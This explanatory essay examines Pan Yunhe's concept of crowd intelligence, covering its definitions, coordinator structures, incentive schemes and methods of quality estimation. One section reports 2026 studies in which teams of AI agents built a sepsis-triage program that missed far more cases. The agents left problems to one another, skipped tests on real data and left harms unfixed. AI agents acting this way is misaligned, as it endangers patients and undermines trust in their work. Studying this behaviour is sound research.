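# Pan Yunhe's Concept of Crowd Intelligence in AI 2.0

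## What Pan Yunhe means by crowd intelligence

Crowd intelligence (群体智能) is the ability of many autonomous individuals, human or machine, working through a shared online platform, to solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Wikipedia, which volunteers write and correct together, is an example. The Chinese computer scientist Pan Yunhe proposed crowd intelligence in 2016 as one of five research directions for "AI 2.0", his name for a new stage of artificial intelligence shaped by the internet, sensors, big data and the demands of society. China's State Council included it in the national AI plan a year later. Pan works at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, is a former executive vice president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and heads the expert committee that advises on the country's AI strategy.

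### The argument of 2016

*Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) starts with three setbacks in the field's sixty-year history. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill concluded in a report that robot research had no value and recommended cancelling it. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began work on a "fifth-generation" computer, whose 1,000 processing units were to draw inferences in parallel from stored knowledge. After ten years and 850 million dollars, the project had made no breakthrough on its key technical problems. Cyc, begun in 1984, was an attempt to write down by hand all the common-sense knowledge that people have. It declined at the end of the 1990s, as search engines gave people access to far more knowledge than Cyc's builders could enter.

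Pan argues that all of these efforts failed because they did not fit the information environment of their time, meaning the networks, devices and data through which a society gathers and passes on what it knows. Pan grants that research also drives AI, but says the environment and the social goals that come with it always influence it more. This explanation fits Cyc well, since its builders typed in knowledge one piece at a time just as the web was making knowledge available in bulk. Pan concludes from Cyc that machines should take knowledge from their surroundings automatically. The explanation fits the other two cases less well, even by Pan's own account. Pan says that AI was still in its infancy when Lighthill wrote, and concludes from the Japanese project that software and innovation should lead and hardware should follow. Neither point is really about the information environment, so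 Pan asserts a common cause more than he demonstrates one.

By 2016, phones, wearable devices, vehicle networks and city sensors were recording what people did and wanted on a scale unavailable to earlier AI projects. Pan describes this as a move from a world of two spaces, the physical world and human society, to a world of three, which adds cyberspace. Research problems that used to come from academic curiosity had begun to come from the needs of hospitals, factories, transport systems and cities. Pan argued that the old aim of "using a computer to simulate human intelligence" was now too narrow, and that researchers should build systems that join people to machines, crowds "organized by machines, humans, and networks", and larger systems such as intelligent cities. The five research directions follow from this: big-data-based intelligence, which turns data into usable knowledge; internet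 crowd intelligence; cross-media intelligence, which handles text, images, sound and video together; human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence; and autonomous intelligent systems such as driverless vehicles.

### What counted as a crowd

Pan's main example of crowd intelligence is EyeWire, an online game from Princeton University's Connectome Project. Players trace single cells and the connections between them by colouring in nerve tissue from the retinas of mammals. Researchers want these maps to understand how the structure of the retina lets it detect motion. Pan reports that 165,000 volunteers from 145 countries had taken part. No single player could have mapped the tissue, and most needed no training in neuroscience to help.

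The other examples are Wikipedia and the question-and-answer services of Zhihu and the Chinese search company Baidu. Unlike EyeWire, these services don't divide the work into equal pieces and hand them out. Contributors choose what to write and respond to what others have written. In all four examples, people do nearly all of the thinking, while machines carry, store and display the results. Pan's statement of goals is more ambitious, describing a crowd of machines, humans and networks in which the machines are organisers in their own right. The 2016 paper gives no example of a crowd with machine members.

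Pan borrowed a scale of difficulty for crowd intelligence from Pietro Michelucci and Janis Dickinson's 2016 *Science* paper, *The Power of Crowds*. The simplest kind is crowdsourcing, in which an organiser gives a task to a large, undefined group through an open call and mainly has to allocate the pieces. Complex workflows are harder because the pieces depend on one another, so someone has to plan how one contributor's output becomes another's input. The hardest kind is the problem-solving ecosystem, whose members collaborate on an open problem with no fixed division of the work to start from. Pan does not place the examples on this scale, but EyeWire looks like crowdsourcing, and Wikipedia has at least some features of an ecosystem. Pan later tied the scale to how strongly a coordinator directs the crowd, as part of a classification of structures.

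EyeWire is good evidence that a crowd can do a huge amount of work when the work divides into small, similar pieces. It is much weaker evidence that a crowd can solve open problems, where nobody knows in advance what the pieces are. Pan admitted that theory and technology were at a preliminary stage, but he also predicted that crowd intelligence would lead to "unprecedented levels of AI". His examples don't support a claim that large.

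For research in China, Pan asked for theory, management methods and organisational technology, and for platforms capable of "collaboration, order, safety, evolution, and learning". He wanted the work applied to science and economic development. Pan listed the platforms' qualities without explaining them. Safety, for example, could mean that the platform withstands attack, that members come to no harm, or that the crowd does no harm to outsiders, and a designer would have to do different things in each case.

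### Three definitions and three test cases

The 2016 paper describes crowd intelligence without defining it. In its account, large crowds show extraordinary abilities when individuals take part and interact on the internet. The result is a new type of intelligent system that builds a higher "community intelligence" on the intelligence of its members. The internet is essential to this description, but the size of the crowd and who may belong to it are left vague.

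A formal definition followed within weeks in *Crowd intelligence in AI 2.0 era*, a survey of the field by Li, Wu and Wang (2017) with co-authors from five Chinese institutions. They wanted to narrow collective intelligence, a term from social psychology, for use in computer science. Their Definition 1 says that crowd intelligence goes beyond the limits of individual intelligence and emerges from the efforts of "massive numbers of autonomous individuals", who must have a motive to take on challenging computational tasks and must work within an internet-based organisation. This is much stricter than Pan's description, because it excludes small groups, however clever their members are, and large groups that happen to behave well without any task. The survey's scope is still broad, and includes traffic monitoring, logistics and services that people order online and receive in person.

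Pan returned to the subject with a definition that moves in another direction. For Pan (2023), in *Structure Analysis of Crowd Intelligence Systems*, an intelligent crowd consists of intelligent members that share one platform and pursue clear goals there "independently", and each member is "either a human or an information system". Crowd intelligence itself becomes the name of the research subject that studies such crowds. Pan adds six general characteristics:

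- The individuals perceive changes around them and adapt.
- They share a platform.
- They follow common rules, which should reduce the conflicts that designers can foresee.
- Membership is open, so that individuals can join or leave at any time.
- The crowd has a store of common knowledge.
- The crowd evolves over time.

The definition no longer sets a minimum size or restricts the platform, which can be any "field or space", so Pan can treat drivers on a road as a crowd and the road as their platform. The common rules still cover order, and evolution has its own entry, but safety has been dropped, and none of the six characteristics concerns protection from harm.

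Wikipedia easily fits all three accounts. It has a very large number of volunteers, an internet platform, rules, open registration and a shared body of knowledge that is also its product. The one awkward fit is with the "computational tasks" of Definition 1, since writing an encyclopedia is computation only in a loose sense. Pan's later definition also covers the automated programs that edit Wikipedia alongside people, whose status under the 2016 description is unclear.

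The definitions exclude ant colonies, even though a colony has many autonomous members and does what no single ant can do. *Literature review on collective intelligence* cites an entomologist's observation that a group of ants acted as if it were one organism. But a colony has no internet, so it meets neither Pan's 2016 description nor Definition 1. The 2023 definition no longer requires the internet, and the ground would serve as a platform, but ants are still excluded because they are neither humans nor information systems. A fleet of drones following ant-like rules would qualify, and Pan names drone fleets as a case. The distinction is a fine one, because the ants and the drones could behave the same way. Pan does not apply it strictly either, since the same paper treats the market economy as a crowd system whose members are enterprises and households.

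The hardest case to classify is a team of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Huanqiu's news report *智源研究院发布2026十大AI技术趋势* (2026) says that in January 2026 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, counted such teams among the year's main trends and argued that common communication protocols now let agents work together on problems in science and industry. Pan's 2016 statement of goals includes machines, but the examples are all human crowds, so it is unclear from the paper whether such teams count. Definition 1 excludes a team of five agents because it is too small, but might admit a team of ten thousand. Its reference to motives fits agents poorly, since an operator starts them. The membership requirement in Pan's later definition admits even the team of five, but whether the team meets all six characteristics depends on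 its design. Agents that one company starts and stops do not join and leave as Wikipedia's editors do, and a team whose members keep nothing from one job to the next does not evolve.

None of the three accounts requires the members of a crowd to differ from one another, and this omission becomes serious when the members are AI agents. In a classic collective intelligence result, which the same literature review retells, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, and their median guess was much better than the experts' guesses. The usual explanation is that people err in different directions, so many of the errors cancel. Copies of a single AI model may well all err in the same direction, in which case a larger team only repeats the mistake. Pan's word "independently" could be read as requiring members to differ, but Pan seems to mean that each member acts without direction, which identical copies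 can also do.

### One Chinese term, three English ones

What belongs in a crowd is harder to settle in English because 群体智能 has several translations. 群体 means a group, whether of people, animals or machines, and 智能 means intelligence. An English translator has to pick a noun for 群体, and each noun suggests a different kind of member.

Pan's papers translate 群体智能 as "crowd intelligence", which suggests people on the internet. Li and colleagues use the same translation in the English version of their paper's title. Another common translation, "swarm intelligence", is the usual English name for coordinated behaviour that arises from simple local rules, as in ants or groups of drones. Members of a swarm don't need to understand the task, whereas Wikipedia editors usually do. "Collective intelligence" is the oldest and broadest of the three terms. It covers groups that act in ways that seem intelligent,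 with or without the internet, and so includes both the ants and the guesses about the ox.

Researchers translate 群体智能 into English in different ways. Wu Wenjun and Wang Huaimin both co-wrote the 2017 survey that used "crowd". They also co-wrote *群体智能及产业集群发展战略研究* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a study of industrial strategy whose official English title uses "collective intelligence". The broader term suits the study, which covers systems of several AI agents, unmanned swarms, open-source software and federated learning, a method by which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. *Four development stages of collective intelligence* (Xiao, 2024) also has 群体智能 in its Chinese title. For readers of translations, "swarm intelligence" may suggest drones when the Chinese author was thinking of Zhihu, and "crowd intelligence" can hide the fact that the Chinese term also covers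 drones.

### Sixty years, and large models

Pan preferred systems that combine people and machines partly because of a forecast. In 2016 Pan wrote that machines might surpass people in specialised fields, and that they already matched or exceeded people in some kinds of recognition, control, translation and prediction. In general intelligence, however, Pan thought this "unlikely to occur in the next 60 years", or before about 2076. Pan opens the case for human-machine hybrids with this forecast, since if machines will not equal people for decades, it makes sense to combine the two. Pan writes the intended result as "1 + 1 > 2" and gives exoskeletons and surgery by human-machine teams as examples. Pan gives no calculation or survey to support the 60-year figure.

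Pan's figure of sixty years now looks long. In June 2026 the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie, who won the 2015 Turing Award, told a conference in Beijing that machine intelligence would surpass humans and run the world by 2050, according to Zhidongxi's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体，图灵奖得主：2050机器智能将主宰世界* (2026). That is about a quarter of a century before Pan's date, and many forecasts current in late 2026 are shorter still. If the shorter forecasts are right, there would still be a case for hybrids, since people may want a say in decisions and may know things that machines do not. But "1 + 1 > 2" would have to be argued task by task, because a person could slow down a machine that was better at every part of a task. Pan's later definition of a crowd is less vulnerable to this problem because it does not require any of the members to be human.

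Pan's more recent statements are about large models, general-purpose AI systems trained on very large amounts of data. In September 2025, Pan proposed that developers could build specialised models first and then train the mature ones together into a general model, as GMT8 Press reported in *Pan Yunhe* (2025). Pan compared this to the way people become specialists before generalists. On the same day, Pan said that specialised models were growing in importance and that developers had to solve hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but false output, according to GMT8 Press' *Pan Yunhe, former Executive Vice President of the Chinese Academy of Engineering* (2025).

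The proposal resembles crowd intelligence in that many limited members produce a wider ability. But every version of crowd intelligence involves autonomous individuals, and specialists stop being autonomous when developers train them into one model. *知识引导下生成式模型协同合作与联合进化* (Wu, Shen et al.), a paper led by Pan's Zhejiang colleague Wu Fei with Pan among its twenty authors, is closer to crowd intelligence. Its title describes a plan for the period after large models, in which generative models cooperate and evolve together under the guidance of knowledge. In this plan the models stay separate, and the crowd consists of machines.

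## How Pan says such systems should be organised

Pan's 2023 paper is mostly about how the members of a crowd, whether drivers, encyclopedia editors or AI models, can coordinate their actions. Pan sorts crowds first by how many types of member they have, and then by how those types relate to one another. In a single-level crowd, every member has only part of the information. A double-layer crowd has a coordinator who sees the whole situation. In a cyclic crowd, services and money circulate between suppliers and users. Pan's case for the coordinator rests almost entirely on one example, a traffic jam.

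### Drivers at a roadblock

Pan's simplest example of a crowd is the drivers on a road, who fit all six of Pan's general characteristics. For example, their common knowledge includes what the signs mean, and the crowd evolves as driving habits change over the years. Pan calls this a "single-type" crowd because every member does the same kind of task. Each driver gets information from nearby vehicles, signs and signals, and nobody collects it for the whole road.

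A driver's actions can have effects that the driver cannot see. Someone who brakes to merge sees the next few cars, but not the queue forming a kilometre back. Pan considers this the main weakness of single-type crowds.

In the example, a roadblock narrows a two-lane road to one lane. Suppose that vehicles travel at s kilometres per minute, with N vehicles on each kilometre of lane. The flow in one lane, in vehicles per minute, is then

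D = s·N

and the total flow is D times the number of lanes, W. (Pan calls D "traffic density", but a number of vehicles per minute is a flow.) Traffic stays smooth if the narrow stretch, road 2, can carry at least as many vehicles as the wide stretch, road 1, delivers:

W₂·s₂·N₂ ≥ W₁·s₁·N₁

With half as many lanes, s·N has to double. The vehicles could drive closer together, but Pan concludes that they must go at least twice as fast if they are already about as close as safety allows.

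For example, using round numbers that are not Pan's, if vehicles in two lanes travel at 60 km/h (1 kilometre per minute), with 20 vehicles on each kilometre of lane, 40 vehicles reach the roadblock each minute. To carry all 40 at the same density, vehicles in the remaining lane would have to travel at 120 km/h. But drivers slow down to merge, and slow down again as they pass the obstacle because it distracts them.

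The usual remedy is to send police officers to direct the merging. The crowd now has two types of member, but Pan still counts it as single-level, because the officers also see only their own part of the road. They can keep order where the lanes join, but they can't stop vehicles from slowing down further back.

### What a coordinator adds

A double-layer crowd has executors, which do the work, and a coordinator above them. The executors perceive their surroundings, communicate with one another and report to the coordinator, which sends them instructions. In Pan's traffic example, the executors are self-driving vehicles and the coordinator is a "vehicle–road network", a road with its own sensors and computers. Pan says that the network's instructions can make merging orderly and double the vehicles' speed, and that only a system of this kind can solve congestion effectively. Another of Pan's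 examples is the unmanned workshop.

In the claim about speed, Pan doubles the vehicles' speed but leaves their density unchanged. This conflicts with one of Pan's premises, that traffic rules set a minimum safe distance for each speed and this distance determines how many vehicles fit on a kilometre of road. Faster vehicles need more distance, so fewer of them fit.

National Highways, which runs England's motorways, advises drivers in *Tailgating and how to avoid it* to leave at least two seconds between vehicles, and at least twice that on wet roads. With two-second gaps, at most 30 vehicles a minute can pass any point in a lane at any speed, and the true limit is slightly lower because the vehicles themselves take time to pass. In the illustration, 20 vehicles per kilometre means one every 50 metres. A car covers 50 metres in 3 seconds at 60 km/h and in 1.5 seconds at 120 km/h, so sending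 40 vehicles a minute through one lane would break the two-second rule. If both lanes were already at the two-second limit, 60 vehicles a minute would arrive and at most 30 could pass, however much the coordinator knew.

Human drivers do sometimes keep shorter gaps. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Validation* puts the capacity of its fastest freeway lanes at 2,400 cars an hour, or 40 a minute. For roadworks that leave one lane of two open, the US Federal Highway Administration's *Speed/Capacity for Work Zones* gives a default of 1,400 vehicles an hour, with a range from 950 to 2,000. The default is about 23 a minute, so the queue in the illustration would grow by 17 vehicles every minute. A coordinator that only made the merging orderly might raise the flow from 23 to nearly 30. Reaching 40 takes shorter gaps, which automated vehicles can keep more safely than people because they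 react faster.

Part of the gain that Pan credits to full information therefore comes from automated driving. According to *Clustering Strategies of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2019), the main benefit of this system, in which cars exchange data and adjust their speed automatically, is shorter gaps between cars. The same paper cites estimates of 3,600 vehicles an hour per lane when 90% of cars have the system, and 4,250 when all do. Simulations in *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) reached 3,400 with 90% connected vehicles and a lane reserved for them. These figures are for open freeways, and a roadblock would probably lower them, but all three are well above the 2,400 an hour in the illustration.

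Field experiments also show that one car can smooth the traffic around it. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes tests with 21 or 22 vehicles on a circular track, where waves of braking appeared without any obstacle. When one of the vehicles switched to automatic speed control, the waves shrank. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports a similar result on an open highway, where a single automated car broke up a stop-and-go wave. Its target speed could come from information about the wider road or only from the speed of nearby traffic. Neither experiment involved a closed lane, but both count against Pan's claim that only a double-layer system can solve congestion.

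A better argument for the coordinator is that it could reroute some vehicles before they reached the roadblock, so that fewer would arrive and none would have to drive faster or closer together. Pan doesn't make this argument, and gives no simulation or measurement of a double-layer system. Pan also doesn't describe how such a system could fail. A coordinator with a faulty map, or one controlled by an attacker, could misdirect every vehicle at once.

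### Managers who cannot give orders

Pan describes a second kind of double-layer crowd, in which providers supply knowledge and a manager builds it into a shared base and sends feedback. The manager sees everything the providers supply and decides how to use it, but can't tell them what to do. Pan suggests this structure for compiling dictionaries of knowledge, for federated learning and for improving supply networks.

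A strong manager makes the plan and the providers carry it out. With a weak manager, the providers make most of the decisions, so they have to communicate more and do more of the reasoning themselves. Pan matches the manager's strength to Michelucci and Dickinson's scale of difficulty: strong in crowdsourcing, medium in complex workflows, and weak in problem-solving ecosystems.

This matching seems to conflict with the traffic example. On the road, the crowd does better when a coordinator takes charge, but Pan wants the manager to step back for the hardest problems. The two views are compatible if the manager's role depends on whether anyone knows in advance what has to happen. At a roadblock, the goal is clear and the difficulty is timing. On an open problem, a manager who can see every contribution may still not know which one will lead to the answer. Pan does not draw this distinction,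 but without it the paper gives a designer little help in deciding how much control a manager should have.

### Suppliers, users and the state

A cyclic crowd has suppliers, users, and a builder who maintains the platform where they meet. Services flow from suppliers to users, and money flows back. Pan's main example is an e-commerce site. Its first suppliers sold goods, and specialists in delivery, finance, advertising and design joined later. Pan thinks this division of labour benefits everyone on the platform, including its owner.

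Pan then applies the model to the whole market economy. Economics textbooks often draw the economy as a loop, in which businesses and households trade goods and labour for money. Pan observes that no one in this loop maintains the platform, and gives this role to government. Government makes laws that keep trading fair, and adjusts and improves the market through research, education and institutions such as the central bank. Because government stands above businesses and households, Pan calls the result a "double-layer cyclic" structure.

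Incentives depend on the structure too. Drivers need no reward beyond an earlier arrival. Command systems such as armies and administrations use education, reward and punishment. Contributors to a knowledge base can be paid by the amount they add, which is easy to count but does not measure accuracy. In a cyclic crowd, suppliers and users motivate each other, and Pan expects this to bring faster growth at lower cost. Pan does not consider what happens when the platform's owner has interests of its own. An owner with few rivals could raise its fees or favour its own goods, and the model includes no safeguard against this.

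Crowds also evolve because their members improve themselves, as when a factory automates, or because the relations between members change, as when a new kind of supplier or market appears. Pan defines this evolution as accumulating knowledge and making progress, so his definition excludes changes for the worse, such as sellers in a marketplace learning to fake reviews.

### Can a coordinator know enough?

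Pan says that government can use "all of the information" to adjust the market. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody can have all of it, because the knowledge an economy depends on exists only in scattered and often contradictory pieces, each held by a different person. One person knows of an idle machine, another of surplus stock or a half-empty ship. Officials cannot collect such knowledge as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot".

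Hayek conceded that this person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and argued that prices provide that information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers all over the world use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. The whole market adjusts even though no participant sees all of it.

Hayek's objection is weak against the intelligent road, because sensors can measure most of what matters there, such as each vehicle's position and speed. It is much stronger against the market model, because no sensor records what a family would give up for a bigger flat, or what a foreman knows about an old machine. Even if the road worked exactly as Pan describes, it would be poor evidence that a government could do the same for an economy.

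The best reply comes from Pan's description of the double layer, in which the executors normally act autonomously and follow the coordinator's instructions only in special circumstances. The government in Pan's market also works mostly through laws, the central bank and education, and Pan does not have it set production targets. A coordinator of this kind can leave most knowledge with the people who have it. The reply works, but it undermines Pan's explanation of why double-layer systems have an advantage, which was that the coordinator has all the information. It also leaves open who decides that circumstances are special. Hayek held that economic problems arise only when something changes, so in his view the person on the spot matters most in an emergency.

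Economists have reopened the question because of AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a head office with two local managers. Let λ be the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when head office directs all the assets together, and α the share of that effort's value that the manager could realise alone. Central ownership is more efficient whenever λ > 1 + 3α. If managers could realise a third of the value alone, joint direction would have to more than double the productivity of their effort. The result reverses if managers can't pass their local knowledge to head office, which is the case Hayek described. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI is now turning much of this knowledge into data that head office can use, and letting head office process far more of it.

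Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also bring knowledge to local decision-makers. A local restaurant owner with good AI could forecast demand as well as a chain does, and platforms such as Shopify already coordinate many small sellers who make their own decisions. These platforms closely resemble Pan's cyclic crowds. If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, Pan's all-seeing coordinator becomes both more realistic and more powerful as AI improves. Pan does not explain in his paper who would check it.

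### Coordinators in teams of AI agents

Researchers can test these structures more directly with teams of AI agents, by giving the same task to the same models under different arrangements. Two studies from 2026 did this, and neither cites Pan, so they are independent evidence.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of nine, made up of a manager and eight coders who could not message one another. All nine ran on the same Anthropic model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five models. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals on the data provided, so the agents had to decide how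 to balance them.

The teams usually made worse choices for patients than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

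The manager could read every file, so the team did not lack access to information. Srinivasan and colleagues attributed much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix the harm when they found it. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task but much less on the news task, though the researchers observed them rather than assigning them at random. Telling coders to report safety concerns to the manager did not reliably help. The best remedy was for the manager to write a safety document and put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with power to change anyone's files. Pan's diagram has no executor who is responsible for the whole system.

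Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different person but had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Across 77 scenarios and five models, they compared teams of these agents to one agent that served everyone. The table gives average results for two Anthropic models when agents on a team could message one another.

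| What the agents shared | Measure | Opus 5: team | Opus 5: single agent | Sonnet 5: team | Sonnet 5: single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of best possible value | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for software changes | Share of best possible value | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

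In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the single agent met a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Larger teams also had a problem with the computing budget. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

Paliskara and colleagues call the single agent a "coordinator", but it has no executors under it, so it is not a double-layer crowd in Pan's sense. Their teams with an added leader are closer to one. On the computing budget, every version of the leader improved the result, even when it could only advise. With four or eight users, a team whose leader was told to rank jobs by value did better than the single agent. This is good evidence for Pan's double layer.

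In the hardest scenario of the software queue, however, adding a leader without guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's score from 65% of the best plan to 38%, and the Sonnet 5 team's from 55% to 44%. When the researchers told the leader and the agents which changes mattered most, and the leader dropped the least important one, the teams reached 95% and 96%. Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities reached 97% without a leader. At the clinic, also without a leader, better instructions to every agent raised the Opus 5 teams to 95.3% and the Sonnet 5 teams to 91.8%, well above the single agent. Clear priorities and good common rules, the third of Pan's six characteristics, could therefore handle much of what Pan assigns to a coordinator.

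The teams often did not need more information. Some of the clinic's patients gave their details over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to get such a patient a timely appointment, at least one agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency by the end. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a similar problem in groups of nine agents that all saw the same record and had eight jobs to complete. Groups running on the model Sol completed an average of 6.00 jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Agents running on the same model tend to make the same choice when they see the same information, so the common knowledge that Pan requires of a crowd can leave them all competing for the same resource.

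## How crowds are recruited, rewarded and checked

Pan describes structures for crowds whose members have already joined and want to help. In practice, someone has to find these people, give them a reason to contribute, and separate their good answers from their bad ones. In their 2017 survey, Li and colleagues turned Pan's general direction into the three research problems of organisation, incentives and quality.

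The survey covers four kinds of platform. On human-computation platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, people do small tasks that computers of the time did badly, such as labelling pictures, usually for a few cents each. On citizen-science platforms, volunteers collect or classify data for researchers, as EyeWire's players do. Software platforms let programmers write, review and combine code for a shared product. In participatory sensing, people and their phones collect data about their surroundings, from street noise to late buses.

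### Hierarchy in open-source software

Most successful open-source projects have a small core of people who do much of the work and a far larger periphery who contribute now and then, even though anyone may read the code and propose a change. Audris Mockus, Roy Fielding and James Herbsleb measured this for the Apache web server in a 2002 study that Li and colleagues cite. Fifteen developers had made more than 80% of the code changes but only about two-thirds of the fixes, and some 3,000 people had reported problems. This makes sense, because writing a new part of a program takes knowledge of the rest of it, while anyone who uses the program may run into a fault.

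Apache also has formal ranks. Anyone can report a fault or submit a change, but only "committers" can alter the official code. Each project's management committee votes on releases and chooses new committers from people who have made good contributions. A single committer can block a change by giving a technical reason.

Apache's management is much closer to Pan's weak manager than to the coordinator of self-driving cars. Its committees do not tell volunteers what to work on, and their main power is to refuse what volunteers offer. Apache therefore supports Pan's view that open problems need light management, but it also shows that light management still involves a hierarchy. It is weaker evidence that hierarchy causes success, because researchers mostly study projects that lasted, and many abandoned projects also had a small core, often of one person.

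### Ten red balloons

Apache's volunteers found the project themselves, but the organiser of an urgent task has to reach people who have never heard of it. In 2009 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested how fast organisers could do this. It put ten red weather balloons at undisclosed places across the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found all ten in 8 hours and 52 minutes. A senior intelligence analyst had called the problem impossible by conventional methods.

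Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010), in *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, describe how the team divided the prize. It set aside $4,000 for each balloon. The finder received $2,000, the person who had recruited the finder received $1,000, that person's recruiter received $500, and so on up the chain. If n people are in the chain, the person in position k receives

4,000 / 2^(n − k + 1) dollars.

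The team explained the scheme to recruits with a story, which *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (2019) reproduces. Alice joins and sends a personal link to Bob, who posts his own link on Facebook. Carol signs up through Bob's link and tweets her own, and Dave uses Carol's link and spots a balloon. Dave gets $2,000, Carol $1,000, Bob $500 and Alice $250. The total is $3,750, and since each payment is half the one before it, no chain can cost more than $4,000.

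If only the finder is paid, someone hoping to find a balloon has a reason to keep quiet, because every friend who hears about the contest becomes a rival. Paying recruiters as well gives them a reason to spread the word. Suppose ten people are searching for a balloon that one of them is certain to find, and all have the same chance. Each can expect $200 on average, a tenth of the $2,000 reward. If one of them tells a friend, there are eleven searchers, and with a reward for the finder alone the expected sum drops to $182. Under the MIT scheme, the recruiter also has a one-in-eleven chance of receiving $1,000 if the friend finds the balloon, which brings the recruiter's expected total to $273. Pickard and colleagues prove more generally that recruiting all of one's friends is the best response to everyone else doing the same, as long as no single person can keep half the population from hearing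 about the task.

Pickard and colleagues point out a loophole in their scheme. Dave could recruit an invented person and report the balloon under that name. He would then collect $2,000 as the finder and $1,000 as the recruiter, while Carol's share would fall to $500. A second false name would raise Dave's total to $3,500, and with enough false names he would collect nearly the whole $4,000. The team found no successful case of this, perhaps because the contest ended before anyone thought of it. A permanent platform could not rely on that and would need some way to check identities.

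It is hard to say how much of the result was due to the payments. The team signed up almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours. They formed 845 separate trees of recruits, the largest with 602 people and the deepest with 14 levels. Leaving aside people who joined alone and recruited nobody, 56% of members recruited no one else. The equivalent share was 60–68% in most of the searches in an earlier email experiment and 91% in a study of online recommendations. But these were different tasks, and leaving out the people who joined alone makes the MIT figure look better. There was also no comparison group, and MIT's name and the publicity around the contest must have helped. The runner-up, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, found nine of the balloons after promising to give its winnings to the Red Cross. Payments that spread along chains of friends evidently work well, but other incentives may work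 too.

Companies have used referral rewards for more routine purposes. *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016) gives Groupon and Dropbox as examples.

### Auctions that keep the losers

A city that wants daily noise readings from people's phones has to keep people taking part, and it doesn't know what price each person would accept. One solution is a reverse auction, in which people bid the price they want and the buyer takes the lowest bids. The main weakness, described in *Incentives*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, is that people with higher prices keep losing and may stop taking part.

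Suppose the city buys two readings a day and three people bid $3, $4.50 and $5. The first two win, and the city pays $7.50. If the third person loses every day and quits, two bidders remain for two places, and both can ask for whatever they like. To prevent this, the city gives losing bidders a participation credit, which it subtracts from their next bid when it ranks the bids but not when it pays. With a credit of $1, the $5 bid is ranked as $4 the next day, beats the bid of $4.50, and earns the full $5. The city now pays $8, which is 50 cents more, to keep a third bidder in the market.

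The credit does not discourage people from overstating their price. Winners receive what they asked for, so someone who would accept $3 has a reason to ask for $4. The slides propose paying each winner the highest price that would still have won. On the first day, both winners would get about $5, because that was the bid they had to beat. A higher bid would not raise their pay and might lose them the sale, so they would have no reason to ask for more than they would accept. This rule would cost the city about $10 instead of $7.50, but without it the bids would probably soon have risen above $3 and $4.50.

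A low price does not guarantee a good reading. TruCentive, a system mentioned in the University of Illinois slides, ties payment to the truth of what people report. A driver who is about to leave a parking space advertises it, and another driver pays for the information. If the buyer confirms having parked there, the seller gets a bonus. If the space was gone, the buyer gets a refund. A buyer who did park could lie to get the refund, but a driver who has parked can later sell the space, so honesty earns more as long as the expected sale is worth more than the refund. The design depends on the buyer going to the space and seeing whether it is free. When a crowd labels a million pictures, nobody can check them all, so the platform has to judge the answers by comparing them with one another.

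### Estimating who is reliable

The simplest way to compare workers' answers is a majority vote, but it counts a careless worker's answer as much as a careful one's. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a better method in 1979. They were interested in patient records, where several doctors may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true one. Their model gives each worker a separate set of error rates, which are the probabilities that the worker will give each possible response for each possible true answer. Someone who often mistakes wolves for dogs, but never dogs for wolves, has a high error rate only when the true answer is "wolf".

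If the platform knew the error rates, it could work out the likely answers, and if it knew the answers, it could work out the error rates. It knows neither, so it uses expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that goes back and forth between the two:

1. Start with a rough guess, for example that the majority is right on every question.
2. Estimate each worker's error rates from the current answers. An uncertain answer counts in part, so a worker who said B on a question where B is 80% likely gets 0.8 of a correct response.
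3. Use these error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The method works without an answer key because careful workers tend to agree, while careless ones make different mistakes from one another. It needs most workers to be better than chance, because the model would fit the data equally well if every inferred answer were reversed and every good worker relabelled as a bad one.

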